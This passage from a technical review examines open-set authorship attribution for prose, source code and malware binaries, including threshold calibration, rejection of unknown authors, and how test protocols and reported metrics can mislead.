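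The kernel researchers did this with another 671 developers. They chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, the share of same-author pairs accepted minus the share of different-author pairs accepted. This gives both kinds of error equal weight, which suits a test where half the pairs match but not a search for forged commits, where nearly every alarm will be false. They also simulated that search by swapping the author labels on 10% of commits. With false alarms limited to 1% of genuine commits, they caught 62.7% of the swaps from the code alone and 77.2% from the messages. If one commit in 10,000 were forged, the code-only detector would raise about 160 false alarms for each forgery it caught.

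One alternative to a fixed threshold is to rank commits for review. In 2021, attackers added two malicious commits to the PHP programming language under the names of real maintainers. The kernel-trained system, which had never seen PHP's developers, ranked 26,680 commits by how unusual each was for its supposed author. A reviewer working down the list would have read 274 legitimate commits before finding both forgeries. The commit messages made the forgeries much easier to find. With a ranking based on code alone, the reviewer would have read 13,622 legitimate commits first.

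Adding authors without retraining also makes a fixed threshold less safe. Suppose each stored author has a 1% chance of matching a given outsider's sample by accident. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one false match among n stored authors is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 10% with ten authors and 63% with a hundred. To keep it at 10% with a hundred, the analyst has to raise the threshold until the chance per author is about 0.1%.

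Miralles-González and colleagues used English fan fiction from the 2019 contest described earlier to measure how much harder attribution becomes when "unknown" is a possible answer. An embedding model called STAR scored 76.1% in closed-set attribution and 59.4% in open-set attribution. One version of LUAR scored 69.6% and 60.6%, so STAR was better at choosing among candidates but slightly worse when it also had to recognize that none of them was the author. The team's own method, which uses a language model's predictions instead of embeddings, fell from 89.0% to 76.1%.

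To make scores comparable between texts, they standardised each text's scores by subtracting the average score over all the candidates' texts and dividing by the standard deviation. This corrects for texts that resemble everybody's, but it makes the score relative again, so, like P1, it can be high even when the true author is not among the candidates.

Another option is to turn the similarity into a probability. Kirby uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to pairs with known answers, and lets the system abstain when the result is close to 50%. In half of those pairs, both texts were by the same author, so the probabilities assume even odds at the start. If the curve gives 95%, the similarity is 19 times as likely for a same-author pair as for a different-author pair. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino,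 2026) treats this number, the likelihood ratio, as a measure of the strength of forensic evidence. Whoever knows the case then sets the starting odds. If Ana is one of 100 equally likely people, the odds that she is the author rise from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16%.

*Probabilistic Evidence Aggregation for Source Code Authorship Verification* (Ortin and Álvarez-Fidalgo, 2026) proposes the same conversion for CLAVE and combines the ratios from several samples. Two independent files with a ratio of 19 each would give a combined ratio of 361 and raise Ana's probability to 78%. Two files from one project are not independent, since they may share a template or a house style, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence. Early results on Python show better calibration than a fixed threshold, but the tests with unknown authors are still to come.

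### Finding the answers most likely to be wrong

Besides the test of distance from the threshold discussed earlier, Erlygin and Zaytsev built a more elaborate way to choose which decisions a person should check. They trained the embedding network on 4,000 authors and used the same test, with 100 other authors in the gallery (the set of stored known authors) and 100 authors outside it.

HolUE combines two kinds of uncertainty. The first arises when a text lies between two gallery authors or near the boundary of what the system accepts. The second arises when the text itself is hard to place, for example because its author was writing on an unusual subject. To capture this second kind, the network gives each text a concentration as well as a position. A low concentration means that the text could belong anywhere in a wide region.

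For the doubt that comes from the gallery, HolUE pictures each known author as a cloud of possible embeddings and assumes that outsiders' embeddings spread evenly over the whole space. Let β be the assumed share of outsiders, K the number of gallery authors, and L how many times likelier the text's position is under one author's cloud than under the even spread. If no other author is plausible,

P(unknown) = β / (β + (1 − β) × L / K).

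With β at 0.5 and 100 authors in the gallery (K = 100), L has to reach 100 before that author is as likely as an outsider. With 1,000 authors, it has to reach 1,000. The required match therefore gets stronger as the gallery grows, whereas a fixed threshold stays the same. The formula's weak point is the assumption that outsiders' texts are spread evenly. Outsiders write in the same language and often in the same genre as the gallery authors, so their texts cluster in the same region as the known authors' texts.

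A small neural network then merges the two kinds of doubt into one score. It learned from another 200 authors, half of them outsiders, which combinations had gone with mistakes, so the calibration included the unknown authors that the curves in *Git Blame Who?* lacked. The table shows how well each score picked out bad decisions when the researchers removed up to half of them, most doubtful first, on the same scale as before (0 is random, 1 is perfect):

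| Outsiders' texts accepted | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the threshold | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Doubt about the text only | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Doubt from the gallery only | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| HolUE (both) | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

HolUE helps most in the first column, where the threshold is strictest and an investigator would most want to work. In the other columns, the gallery score alone does nearly as well. Erlygin and Zaytsev report a 240% improvement at the 50% setting, but they measure it against the text-only score, the weakest in the table. Measured against plain distance from the threshold, the improvement is about 30%. HolUE only ranks the system's answers for checking and doesn't change them.

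### From rejected samples to new authors

Rejected texts that resemble one another may share an author. Leo and Kalita (2019), in *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning*, automated this inference. Their system trains a neural classifier on a few authors, then tests it on texts by those authors and others. Three outlier detectors vote on which texts to reject. A clustering algorithm groups the rejected texts by similarity, and the system treats the dominant group as a new author with an invented label. It then retrains the classifier with the added class and repeats the process.

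The experiments used excerpts by 50 Victorian writers and news stories by 50 Reuters journalists. When the test included five known authors and three unknown ones, accuracy rose from 56% to 85% on the Victorian texts and from 55% to 83% on the news. The starting figures are low mainly because the classifier had no class for three of the eight authors. If all eight wrote equally many test texts, even a perfect closed-set classifier would score only 62.5%.

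The groups matched the real authors poorly. Leo and Kalita scored them by V-measure, which is 1 when every group contains only one author's texts and each author's texts are all in one group. The best algorithm scored between 0.24 and 0.33. High accuracy after retraining therefore does not prove that each new class corresponds to a real author, because a classifier can also learn to recognise a group of mixed authorship well.

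Results were better when only one new author arrived at a time. Leo and Kalita rated the new group by averaging three shares: how much of it came from its main author, how much of that author's work it captured, and how much of it was by outsiders at all. This average fell as the number of authors known at the start rose:

| Authors known at the start | Victorian writers | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
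| 5 | 0.687 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.593 | 0.754 |
| 15 | 0.529 | 0.764 |
| 20 | 0.387 | 0.681 |

If the texts include only one author the system was never trained on, that author can be confused only with known authors whose texts the system wrongly rejected. In a real case, the number of such outside authors is unknown.

Many of the texts a classifier rejects as the work of unknown authors can be by known authors. In *Git Blame Who?*, the 70% threshold for single code fragments rejected 99% of fragments by unknown authors but also about 80% of those by known authors. If half of all fragments were by known authors, those fragments would make up about 45% of the rejected ones. An algorithm that groups the rejected fragments by author may well identify a known author as a new one.

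Such mistakes accumulate because each round trains on the labels from the round before. Suppose a fifth of the texts in a new group are actually unusual pieces by Ana. After retraining, the classifier treats that side of her style as the invented author's and assigns more of her work to that author, and the next round trains on those labels. If each round independently had a 90% chance of creating a sound new class, the chance of five sound classes after five rounds would be 59%. Leo and Kalita observed this build-up of errors and blamed most of it on the clustering.

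An embedding system can limit the damage from a wrong grouping by storing the group as a provisional author without retraining the network. If evidence later shows that two of the ten files are Ana's, the analyst can move them, because no model was trained on the error. To name the provisional author, the analyst needs a matching sample by a named person or evidence from outside the texts.

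## Attributing compiled programs and malware

The systems described so far mostly analyze prose or source code. Someone who finds malware on a server usually has only the compiled program, or binary, which contains the machine instructions a compiler produced from the source code. A binary preserves less of its author's style than source code does. Researchers also cannot be sure who wrote the malware samples they use to train a classifier.

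### What a compiler removes and adds

Suppose Ana writes a function that totals the prices in a shopping basket, with a comment, neat indentation and a variable called "totalPrice". The compiler drops all three because the processor doesn't need them. *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* (Alrabaee, Shirani and colleagues, 2017) lists names, comments and code organisation among the features that compilation is likely to destroy. Function names may stay in the file as symbols, which help with debugging, unless the developer strips them out.

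At higher optimisation settings, the compiler also reorders instructions to make the program faster and copies short functions into the places that call them. If Ana's code calls a short function that Ben wrote, his code can end up inside hers. The compiler adds code that neither of them wrote, such as start-up routines. A small program that includes a large library may consist mostly of other people's work.

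The binary still reflects some of Ana's habits, such as which operations she chose, how deeply she nested her loops and which library functions she called. It also contains text the program needs when it runs, such as error messages.

### Getting the style back

The best-known study of compiled code is by Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*. It has the same lead author as the 2015 work on source code and uses the same kind of classifier, a random forest. The features come from three sources:

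1. Two disassemblers turn the bytes into readable instructions. The researchers count single instructions and short runs of them, along with any text strings and symbols.
2. One disassembler also draws a control-flow graph, which shows which blocks of instructions can follow which.
3. A decompiler translates the program into something like the C language, and a parser builds a syntax tree from the result.

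Decompiled code is a poor copy of the original. Seventy lines of source became about 900 lines on average, and the features of the decompiled code had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to those of the source. But when Caliskan and colleagues trained a model to predict the source features from the decompiled ones, the similarity rose to 0.81, which means that much of the style survived in an altered form.

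Nine files from each of 100 programmers gave about 705,000 features, and a random forest using all of them identified the programmer correctly only slightly more than 30% of the time. Keeping only the features with positive information gain raised accuracy to 90%. A second step removed features that largely duplicated others, leaving 53 and raising accuracy to 96%. Of these, 35 were single instructions or short sequences of instructions from the simpler disassembler, which can't distinguish code from data.

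Choosing features on the same files used to measure accuracy can make a classifier seem more accurate than it is. The researchers therefore tested the 53 features on 100 other programmers, with a newly trained random forest, and again got 96% accuracy.

These are the main closed-world results:

| Programs | Programmers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contest code, no optimisation | 20 | 99% |
| Contest code, no optimisation | 100 | 96% |
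| Contest code, no optimisation | 600 | 83% |
| Contest code, highest optimisation | 100 | 89% |
| Contest code, obfuscated | 100 | 88% |
| Contest code, symbols stripped | 100 | about 72% |
| GitHub code | 50 | 65% |

An earlier system by Rosenblum and colleagues had reached 51% with 191 programmers, where this one reached 92%.

Stripping the symbols lowered accuracy the most on contest code, by 24 points. The features had been chosen on unstripped files, so choosing them again on stripped files might recover some of the loss. But the tests used a Linux file format that usually keeps the names of shared-library functions even after stripping. Other formats may not keep them, so accuracy could fall further.

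The researchers compiled all the contest code themselves, with the same compiler and settings for training and test files. Otherwise, they point out, the forest might learn to recognise the compiler instead of the author. For the same reason, they trained on obfuscated files before testing on obfuscated files. An investigator would have to identify the compiler first. Earlier tools did this with 99% accuracy for the compiler family and 92% for the version. If the investigator got the compiler wrong, the classifier might also reject Ana's program as an outsider's merely because she had changed compilers.

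### Nine hundred files by outsiders

Caliskan and colleagues mainly treat attribution as a closed-world task, but they also tested files whose authors were missing from the training data. They gave a random forest trained on 100 contestants 900 files by 100 others, and scored each file by P1 − P2, the gap between the top two vote shares. The gap averaged 0.40 for these files and 0.49 for the 40 files by known authors that the forest misattributed.

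Those scores are far above the 15% vote share that separated known authors from outsiders in source code. The two scores measure different things, but a gap of 0.40 means that at least 40% of the trees voted for the same wrong person. Perhaps 53 strong features make the trees agree more often, even about outsiders.

The researchers then combined the 900 outsiders' files with 900 by known authors and tried different thresholds. They counted a decision as right if the system accepted a correct name, or rejected an outsider or a wrong name. At a threshold of about 0.72, the system was right on 90% of the 1,800 files. Answering "unknown" every time would have been right on 52% (940 of 1,800).

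The remaining 10% is 180 errors, some mix of accepted outsiders and rejected true matches. The false accusation rate is at most 20%, the rate if all 180 were accepted outsiders. The threshold also came from the same 1,800 files used to measure the 90% accuracy, so it might do worse on new files.

In May 2016 somebody leaked the private messages of Nulled.IO, a forum where members traded stolen passwords and cracking software. The researchers also tested their classifier on 13 Windows programs that four members had claimed as their own. Three members had enough programs to train on, and the classifier attributed all of their files correctly. The fourth had only one program, so the researchers used it to represent an unknown author. That program got the lowest score, around 0.4, and the system rejected it.

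One rejected outsider is very weak evidence. A system that wrongly accepted half of all outsiders would pass this test half the time.

### OCEAN: two functions, no known authors

An investigator who has no samples by any suspect can't use a random forest. OCEAN, which Mächtle and colleagues released in December 2024, estimates whether the same person wrote two compiled functions, even with no earlier work by either author. It compares the functions' embeddings, which come from UniXcoder, a network pretrained on large amounts of code that the researchers trained further with contrastive learning.

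OCEAN introduces two datasets built from real projects. The training set, Conan, has 42,134 functions by 1,254 authors from 464 C and C++ projects. Snoopy, used only for testing, has 9,458 functions by 344 authors from seven well-known projects: Bitcoin, Curl, GLibC, Nginx, OpenSSH, PHP and Redis. Testing on separate projects matters because a network can learn the quirks of one collection and seem better than it is. Both functions in each test pair also came from the same binary, so OCEAN couldn't score well just by telling projects apart.

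The labels come from each project's edit history. A function counts as one person's if that person contributed at least 51% of it. This rule is generous because it can credit one person with a function that others helped write, and the average Snoopy function had 2.19 authors.

The network's AUROC on Snoopy depended heavily on the form of the input code. It was 0.92 with the original source, 0.86 with decompiled code, 0.85 with assembly instructions and 0.75 with raw bytes.

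Training on real projects helped as well. In a comparison on single-author source code, a network trained on contest solutions had an AUROC of 0.95 on other contestants but 0.88 on Snoopy. The same network reached 0.94 on Snoopy when trained on Conan instead.

To test the effect of compiler optimisation, Mächtle and colleagues recompiled five of the seven projects at every level. The AUROC was 0.82 without optimisation, 0.83 at level 1, 0.86 at level 2 and 0.82 at level 3, the highest level. Optimisation therefore does little harm. The paper reports 0.86 for "high compiler optimizations", but that score is from level 2. The researchers suggest that level 2 may have been the most common setting in the training data. They did not report a test on stripped binaries, which were the hardest case for the 2018 classifier.

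### Why an AUROC of 0.86 is not enough for a search

An AUROC of 0.86 means that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair 86% of the time. In a search, a same-author pair must outscore many different-author pairs to rank first.

Suppose an investigator has one function from a piece of malware and a collection of 5,001 functions from public projects. The malware's author wrote exactly one of them. Each of the other 5,000 has, on average, a 14% chance of scoring higher than the true match. The expected number that do is

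5,000 × (1 − 0.86) = 700,

so the true match would come about 701st on average. An investigator who read the top ten would probably never see it.

Setting a threshold doesn't make the search reliable. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a search of this size needs one that almost no wrong pair can pass. If the scores of true and wrong pairs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.86 would put the curves about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that let through 0.1% of wrong pairs would then accept only 6% of true ones. The investigator would get five false matches and have a 6% chance of finding the real one. Two systems with the same AUROC can differ a lot at such strict thresholds, so researchers have to measure the share of true pairs accepted there directly.

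The odds improve if the author has more code in the collection. With 50 functions by the same person, about three would pass the strict threshold. The five false matches would probably point to several people, so three matches to one name would stand out.

Mächtle and colleagues propose a similarity threshold of 0.72 for a single pair. The median similarity was 0.94 for same-author pairs but 0.73 for different-author pairs, so at least half of the different-author pairs would pass as matches. The threshold is useful only for spotting pairs that are very unlikely to share an author.

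### A planted function in OpenSSH

OCEAN also looks for a newcomer's code in a software update. It compares each changed or added function with every function in the old version. If a function isn't close to any of them, somebody new may have written it.

With many comparisons, some old function will be close to the new one by luck, so the threshold has to depend on their number. The researchers fitted a curve to the distances between functions by the same author, where distance is one minus similarity. If f(x) is the density of that curve and F(x) is the share of distances below x, the smallest of n independent distances has the density

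n × f(x) × (1 − F(x))ⁿ⁻¹.

The threshold is the average of this smallest distance. For n = 1, it is the average same-author distance, 0.28, which gives the similarity threshold of 0.72. For n = 1,293, it falls to 0.0119.

The test used OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote access. Version 9.7 had 1,293 functions, and version 9.8 changed or added 405. The researchers added one more function to these, taken from ransomware that encrypts the whole file system. They had ChatGPT adapt it from Windows to Linux, then used OpenSSH's own tools to match the project's coding style. They dropped all functions with fewer than 50 instructions, which left 137 to check. The planted function was the only one above the threshold.

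The result is promising, but the planted function's novelty may explain it just as well as its authorship. Many of the other 136 functions were edited versions of functions in 9.7 and could match their earlier versions almost perfectly, while the planted function had no earlier version. A fairer test would compare it only with new functions by established OpenSSH developers.

The threshold is further evidence of this. It is an average, so if the model were right, a sizeable share of the legitimate functions should have scored above it. None did, probably because so many had an older copy to match. The model also assumes that the new function's author wrote all 1,293 old functions, but no single OpenSSH developer wrote them all.

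There was only one planted function, and encrypting a file system is unlike anything else OpenSSH does. A back door made of a few altered lines would be harder to find, and the 50-instruction minimum might exclude it.

### Why malware makes rejection hard to calibrate

Gray and colleagues reviewed 18 systems for attributing binaries, published between 2011 and 2020, and concluded that all of them assume a closed world. They make a partial exception for Rosenblum and colleagues' system, which could also group programs whose authors were unknown. They seem to have overlooked the 2018 study's test with 900 outsiders' files, although that study is among the 18. They also couldn't complete a test on malware with any of the systems, mostly because the software wasn't available.

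Adding a rejection threshold to such a system would be easy, but calibrating it requires reliable samples by known authors and by outsiders, and neither kind is available for malware.

Malware labels usually name a group, often one that analysts believe works for a state, and come from security companies' reports. Different companies use different names for the same group. Sofacy, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, has 11 aliases in the survey's list. When Gray and colleagues built a dataset of 15,660 samples, they used a program that searched public reports for malware fingerprints and assigned each one the most likely group name nearby. They treated every alias as a separate group because analysts often disagree. This is reasonable, but a supposedly unknown group in the dataset may be a known group under another name.

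Suppose an analyst tests a system on 1,000 samples by supposed outsiders, but a group on the candidate list wrote 50 of them. A perfect system would name that group 50 times and be scored with a false accusation rate of 5%. To bring the rate down to 1%, the analyst would have to raise the threshold until the system rejected at least 40 correct matches.

Some malware authors plant false clues about who wrote their code. The people behind Olympic Destroyer included code from other attackers' campaigns and text in misleading languages. Analysts blamed groups from Russia, Iran, China and North Korea, depending on which clues they found. Rejecting matches that score below a threshold gives little protection against a good forgery, because the forger is trying to produce a high score for somebody else.

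Even a correct label refers to a team of programmers. *End-to-End Deep Neural Networks and Transfer Learning for Automatic Analysis* (Rosenberg, Sicard and David, 2019) points out that a state usually has several units that develop malware, each with several developers. One programmer's work may look nothing like a colleague's, so a threshold loose enough to accept the whole team will also accept more outsiders. A new team member's first program may also look like an outsider's. Only four of the 18 systems in the survey allow for more than one author per program.

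Groups also share code. Turla, which analysts link to Russia, and Oil Rig, which they link to Iran, both use a tool called PsExec. When malware source code leaks, other attackers copy it. An outsider who reuses a known group's code can score as high as the group itself, as with the copied snippets on underground forums. Eight of the 18 systems try to filter out shared libraries, but they do so only for C and C++.

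A fair sample of unknown authors is the hardest thing to obtain. Public collections contain the groups that somebody caught and wrote about. Gray and colleagues found no group from a Western country in a list of the ten most prominent, and suspect that the mostly American companies behind the data focus on groups from other countries. In their dataset, two groups account for almost half of all samples, and 127 of the 164 groups have fewer than 50 samples each. A threshold tuned on these groups may not work for a group that has so far avoided attention.

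### Naming a country instead

One response is to attribute malware more broadly, to the state that developed it. Rosenberg and colleagues trained a neural network to do this. They ran each program in a sandbox (an isolated computer that records what the program does) and noted which of 50,000 common words appeared in the resulting report. The training data came from four malware families, two attributed to China and two to Russia. The network correctly classified 98.6% of 1,000 test files from two other families, one attributed to each country.

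This test is stricter than most because the network's training data included neither family. But 1,000 files from two families are closer to two independent tests than to 1,000. A network that assigned all of a family's files to one of two countries at random would get both families right a quarter of the time.

The network also had only two possible outputs, China and Russia, so it would have to assign North Korean malware to one of them. This is still closed-world attribution, even though the classes are countries rather than individual authors.

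### Leaving whole groups out

Researchers tested malware attribution on unseen threat groups more thoroughly in 2026. In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) list 17 earlier approaches to attributing malware to threat groups, only one of which had been tested on groups missing from training.

Their system has separate classifiers for each group, which decide whether a sample belongs to that group. It runs them in order, starting with the one that did best on the training data, and attributes the sample to the group of the first classifier that accepts it. If none accepts it, the system names no group. This order prevents an unreliable classifier from overriding a reliable one just because it produces higher scores. A strict version of the system uses classifiers tuned to avoid wrong attributions, and a broad version adds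 a second set that accepts more samples.

The first tests used 3,594 samples from 12 groups. The researchers left out one group at a time and retrained everything without it. Removing only that group's own classifier would not have been enough, since the other 11 would still have learned from its samples what "not this group" looks like. The table gives precision, the share of names that are right, averaged over the groups according to size, and the share of the missing group's samples that the system declined to name:

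| | No group missing | One group missing (average) | Gorgon Group missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier: precision | 91% | 78% | 54% |
| Broad version: precision | 95% | 87% | 67% |
| Broad version: missing group rejected | – | 45% | 34% |
| Strict version: precision | 98% | 96% | 76% |
| Strict version: missing group rejected | – | 88% | 53% |

The strict version is clearly better with unseen groups but less accurate with known ones, where it identifies the right group for 78% of samples, compared with 90% for the ordinary classifier.

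Rejection rates varied widely between groups. The strict version rejected every sample by two of the missing groups but only 53% of those by Gorgon Group, and it attributed many of the rest to APT28. Analysts suspect that Gorgon Group is based in Pakistan and APT28 in Russia, so this mistake could lead investigators to the wrong country. The 88% average counts every group equally, but Gorgon Group supplied over a quarter of the samples. Weighting by samples lowers the average to about 81%.

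The choice of version can affect the rejection rate more than the choice of which group to leave out. When Equation Group was left out, the broad version rejected none of the group's samples and the strict version rejected 99%.

Williams and colleagues then merged two datasets, which gave them 72 groups. The datasets shared 514 samples, and 99% of these had matching labels. This agreement suggests the labels are reliable, though matching labels can also come from the same mistaken report. The researchers trained the strict version on the 12 largest groups and tested it on all 72. The system rejected 94% of the samples from the 60 unseen groups, and the paper reports 92% precision.

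The paper's own counts suggest a much lower figure. They work out roughly as follows:

| | Samples | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 known groups | 904 | 624 | 9 | 271 |
| 60 unseen groups | 5,615 | 0 | 337 | 5,278 |
| Total | 6,519 | 624 | 346 | 5,549 |

Of the 970 samples that got a name, about 64% got the right one. The 92% is again an average over the known groups, so it can stay high if most of the false matches fall on one or two small groups. The paper also reports 95% accuracy on the samples that got a name, which this averaging can't explain.

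Known groups supplied only 14% of the samples, so an ordinary classifier with 90% closed-world accuracy would have been right about 12% of the time, compared with 64% for the strict version. If known groups had supplied half the samples, about 91% of the names the strict version gave would have been right.

The only earlier approach tested this way, by Rani and colleagues in 2024, also rejected 94% of samples by unseen groups, which made up 43% of the test samples. But according to Williams and colleagues, Rani and colleagues set the threshold using the test data, which may have inflated the result.

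Analysts had already named all 60 unseen groups and collected their malware, so the groups were new only to the classifier. A test like this can't include groups that nobody has identified yet, and those groups may be better at hiding their style or imitating someone else's.

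## Testing a system against unknown authors

Williams and colleagues tested their malware system by leaving whole groups out of the training data. The same method works for any attribution system, but the result depends on which authors the researchers leave out, how they choose the threshold and which figures they report.

### Splitting the authors

The first step is to divide the authors, and not just their files, into three sets:

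1. Known authors, who are the candidates. The system trains on some of their files, and the researchers hold back others for tuning and for the final test.
2. Unknown authors for tuning. The researchers use their files to choose the threshold.
3. Unknown authors for the final test. Nobody runs the system on their files until the threshold is fixed.

An embedding system needs another set of authors to train its network. Erlygin and Zaytsev kept these sets separate in their experiment on prose and also used different known authors for tuning and for the final test.

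Results on the second set can be much better than results on the third. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) studied this in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, using photographs, where the classes are kinds of object instead of people. They compared an ordinary neural network with one that also trained on "negatives", pictures of things outside the known classes. The second network learned to spread its confidence evenly over the known classes when given a negative.

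Training an image network on negatives, which are examples from outside the known classes, made it better at rejecting new pictures of the same negatives, but much of the advantage disappeared with kinds of object that were absent from training. Palechor and colleagues measured how many known pictures each network classified correctly at a threshold that accepted 10% of the unknown ones. When the known classes were dog breeds and the unknown ones were not animals, the extra training raised this share from 54.9% to 66.7%. When both came from the same broad mix of animals, plants and objects, the share rose only from 54.0% to 56.8%. Similarly, an authorship system tuned on ten outsiders may have learned to reject mainly those ten people.

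The final set also has to be large. Suppose a system makes no false accusations in a test with one file from each of n unknown authors. If its underlying false accusation rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when n reaches 299. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% therefore requires a test with about 300 unknown authors and no errors. Ten files from each of 30 people are a poor substitute, because one person's files share a style.

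### Keeping projects, tasks and dates apart

A system can also reject outsiders for the wrong reason, such as unfamiliar subject matter or library calls.

Ana's test files should come from a different project and a later period than her training files, so that the classifier can't identify her by subject matter. Dmitri's test files should come from the same project and period as Ana's test files, so that the classifier can't reject him just because his subject matter is unfamiliar. Palechor and colleagues similarly avoid taking the unknown classes from a separate dataset, because that could make them easy to reject.

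In contests and coursework, the equivalent of a project is a task. Yemets and Horváth tested each author only on tasks that were missing from that author's training files. In *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education*, Horváth (2026) held out one whole assignment at a time for every author.

In all ten comparisons that Horváth lists, the random split gave lower accuracy, for example 18.7% against 29.2% for one group of students. This is unexpected, because mixing the tasks at random ought to make attribution easier. Horváth warns that the random split also changed the size and make-up of the training data. Researchers have to keep the amount of training code equal to measure how much a system gains when the same tasks appear in both training and testing.

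### Choosing difficult outsiders

Some unknown authors are much harder to reject than others. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) shows this for programs that generate images. The researchers randomly divided 27 generators into 17 known and 10 unknown, and repeated the draw five times. Modified versions of a known generator were the hardest to reject. Midjourney 6 was also seldom rejected when Midjourney 7 was known.

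With programmers, the nearest equivalents are teammates who follow the same house style and students who learned from the same examples. A test should include such people and report their results separately, since an average over all outsiders depends on how many of them resemble a candidate. Known relationships won't reveal every hard case, however. In the image study, the system also failed to reject most images from DALL·E 3 and Grok-2. Researchers can look for others by using a separate model to find the outsiders whose code is most similar to a candidate's.

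Repeating the test with different random splits of known and unknown authors, as the image researchers did, shows how much the result depends on the split. Testers should also vary the number of candidates and set a new threshold each time, because vote shares shrink and accidental matches become more common as the list grows. The in-set share, p, is easier to vary because its effect can be calculated without a new experiment.

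### Which figures to report

Consider an invented test with five files by known authors and five by unknown authors. The table lists the system's confidence in each file's top candidate:

| Known author's file | Name given | Unknown author's file |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | right | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | right | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | right | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.55, four of the known authors' files pass, three with the right name and one with a wrong one. One unknown author's file also passes. The share of known authors' files that get the right name, c, is 3/5, or 60%, and the share that get a wrong name, w, is 1/5, or 20%. The false accusation rate, f, is also 1/5, or 20%.

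Precision, the share of names that are right, also depends on p:

precision = (p × c) / (p × (c + w) + (1 − p) × f).

At p = 0.5, this is 0.30 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 60%. At p = 0.1, it is 0.06 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 23%. The same steps give the other rows:

| Threshold | False accusation rate | Known authors correctly named | Precision at p = 0.5 | Precision at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 40% | 8% |
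| 0.35 | 40% | 80% | 57% | 17% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 23% |
| 0.78 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

(The perfect precision in the last row rests on two correct names and five outsiders, so it means very little.)

The most useful figures are the false accusation rate and the share of known authors correctly named, and researchers should report them together. Plotting one against the other at every threshold gives the open-set classification rate curve, which *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) adapted from face recognition. Each figure is calculated from files by only known or only unknown authors, so the curve doesn't depend on the mix of the two in the test. That mix did affect the F1 scores in *Git Blame Who?*, because unknown authors supplied most of the samples.

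Systems are easier to compare at a single point on the curve. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports the share of known samples classified correctly at a false-positive rate of 5%. When the classes are people, a false positive is a false accusation, and 5% is still high for an investigator with thousands of files to check. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) says that most applications need very low false-positive rates, which some systems can't reach. If many unknown samples get the maximum score, no threshold can separate them from known ones.

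Choosing by closed-set accuracy would have meant picking the wrong network in the hardest test by Palechor and colleagues. Without rejection, the ordinary network classified 77.7% of known pictures correctly, compared with 76.3% for the network trained on negatives. But no threshold brought the ordinary network's false-positive rate down to 1%, while the network trained on negatives still classified 29.8% of known pictures correctly at that rate.

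AUROC is misleading for a different reason. It ignores which author the system names. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen file by a known author scores higher than one by an unknown author. In the invented test, this is true of 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. It would still be 0.84 if the system had given the wrong name to all five files by known authors.

In verification, AUROC does reflect whether the match is right, but it can still be high when there are many false matches, as in the example of a malware search. Horváth compared contest solutions with the profiles of 500 contestants and got an AUROC of 0.959, but the average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall, was only 0.067. With 200 contestants, AUROC was barely higher, at 0.970, but average precision was more than twice as high, at 0.153.

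Tests on balanced pairs hide the same problem. *MACAA* (2026), which tests verification on source code, uses roughly equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs and describes this as standard practice. A verifier that accepts 90% of same-author pairs and 10% of different-author pairs has a precision of 90% on a balanced test, but about 8% if only one pair in a hundred is by the same author.

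Averages can also hide differences between candidates. *GHOST* (2025) criticises open-set evaluations for overlooking differences between classes, and reports results separately for the best and worst tenth of classes. In attribution, even when the false accusation rate is 1%, nearly all the false accusations may fall on one person, so a test should also count them for each candidate.

All these figures depend on a threshold, which has to be chosen using the tuning authors' texts. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* uses a measure that includes this step, choosing the threshold on validation data with both known and unknown samples.

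### From contests to classrooms

High accuracy on contest code often fails to carry over to other code. Yemets and Horváth found this with known authors only, so their results show how much damage a change of setting can do before any outsider appears. Besides CodeBERT, which did little or no better than guessing on the coursework, they trained a simpler network that reads code character by character. It allows a comparison at equal numbers of authors:

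| Authors | Contest code | Coursework |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.8% | 17.6% |
| 200 | 93.9% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 89.2% | 7.7% |

More code per student raised accuracy only slightly, from 4.3% with 5 files each to 7.8% with 15. For contestants, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 5 solutions each to 93.7% with 13.

A rejection threshold would not have made the system usable on the hardest coursework. When the models answered only in their most confident cases, accuracy came close to 100% on contest code but stayed too low to be useful on the fully specified assignments. In verification, the AUROC on those assignments was 0.50, the same as chance. A threshold works only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and on these assignments it evidently wasn't.

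All the students attended one university. The labels record who submitted each program, not necessarily who wrote it. If a student submitted a friend's work and the model attributed it to the friend, the test would count that correct answer as an error.

Horváth got better results by adding information from the students' repositories, such as how often they saved changes and how close to the deadline they worked. Average accuracy among 100 or 200 students rose from 9.4% to 23.3%, and the AUROC for verification rose from 0.556 to 0.752. This study also tested only known authors. The added features describe whoever uses the repository, so they may do little to expose an outsider, for example when a student uploads a stranger's code bit by bit on the student's usual schedule.

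### What the 43% drop on real projects means

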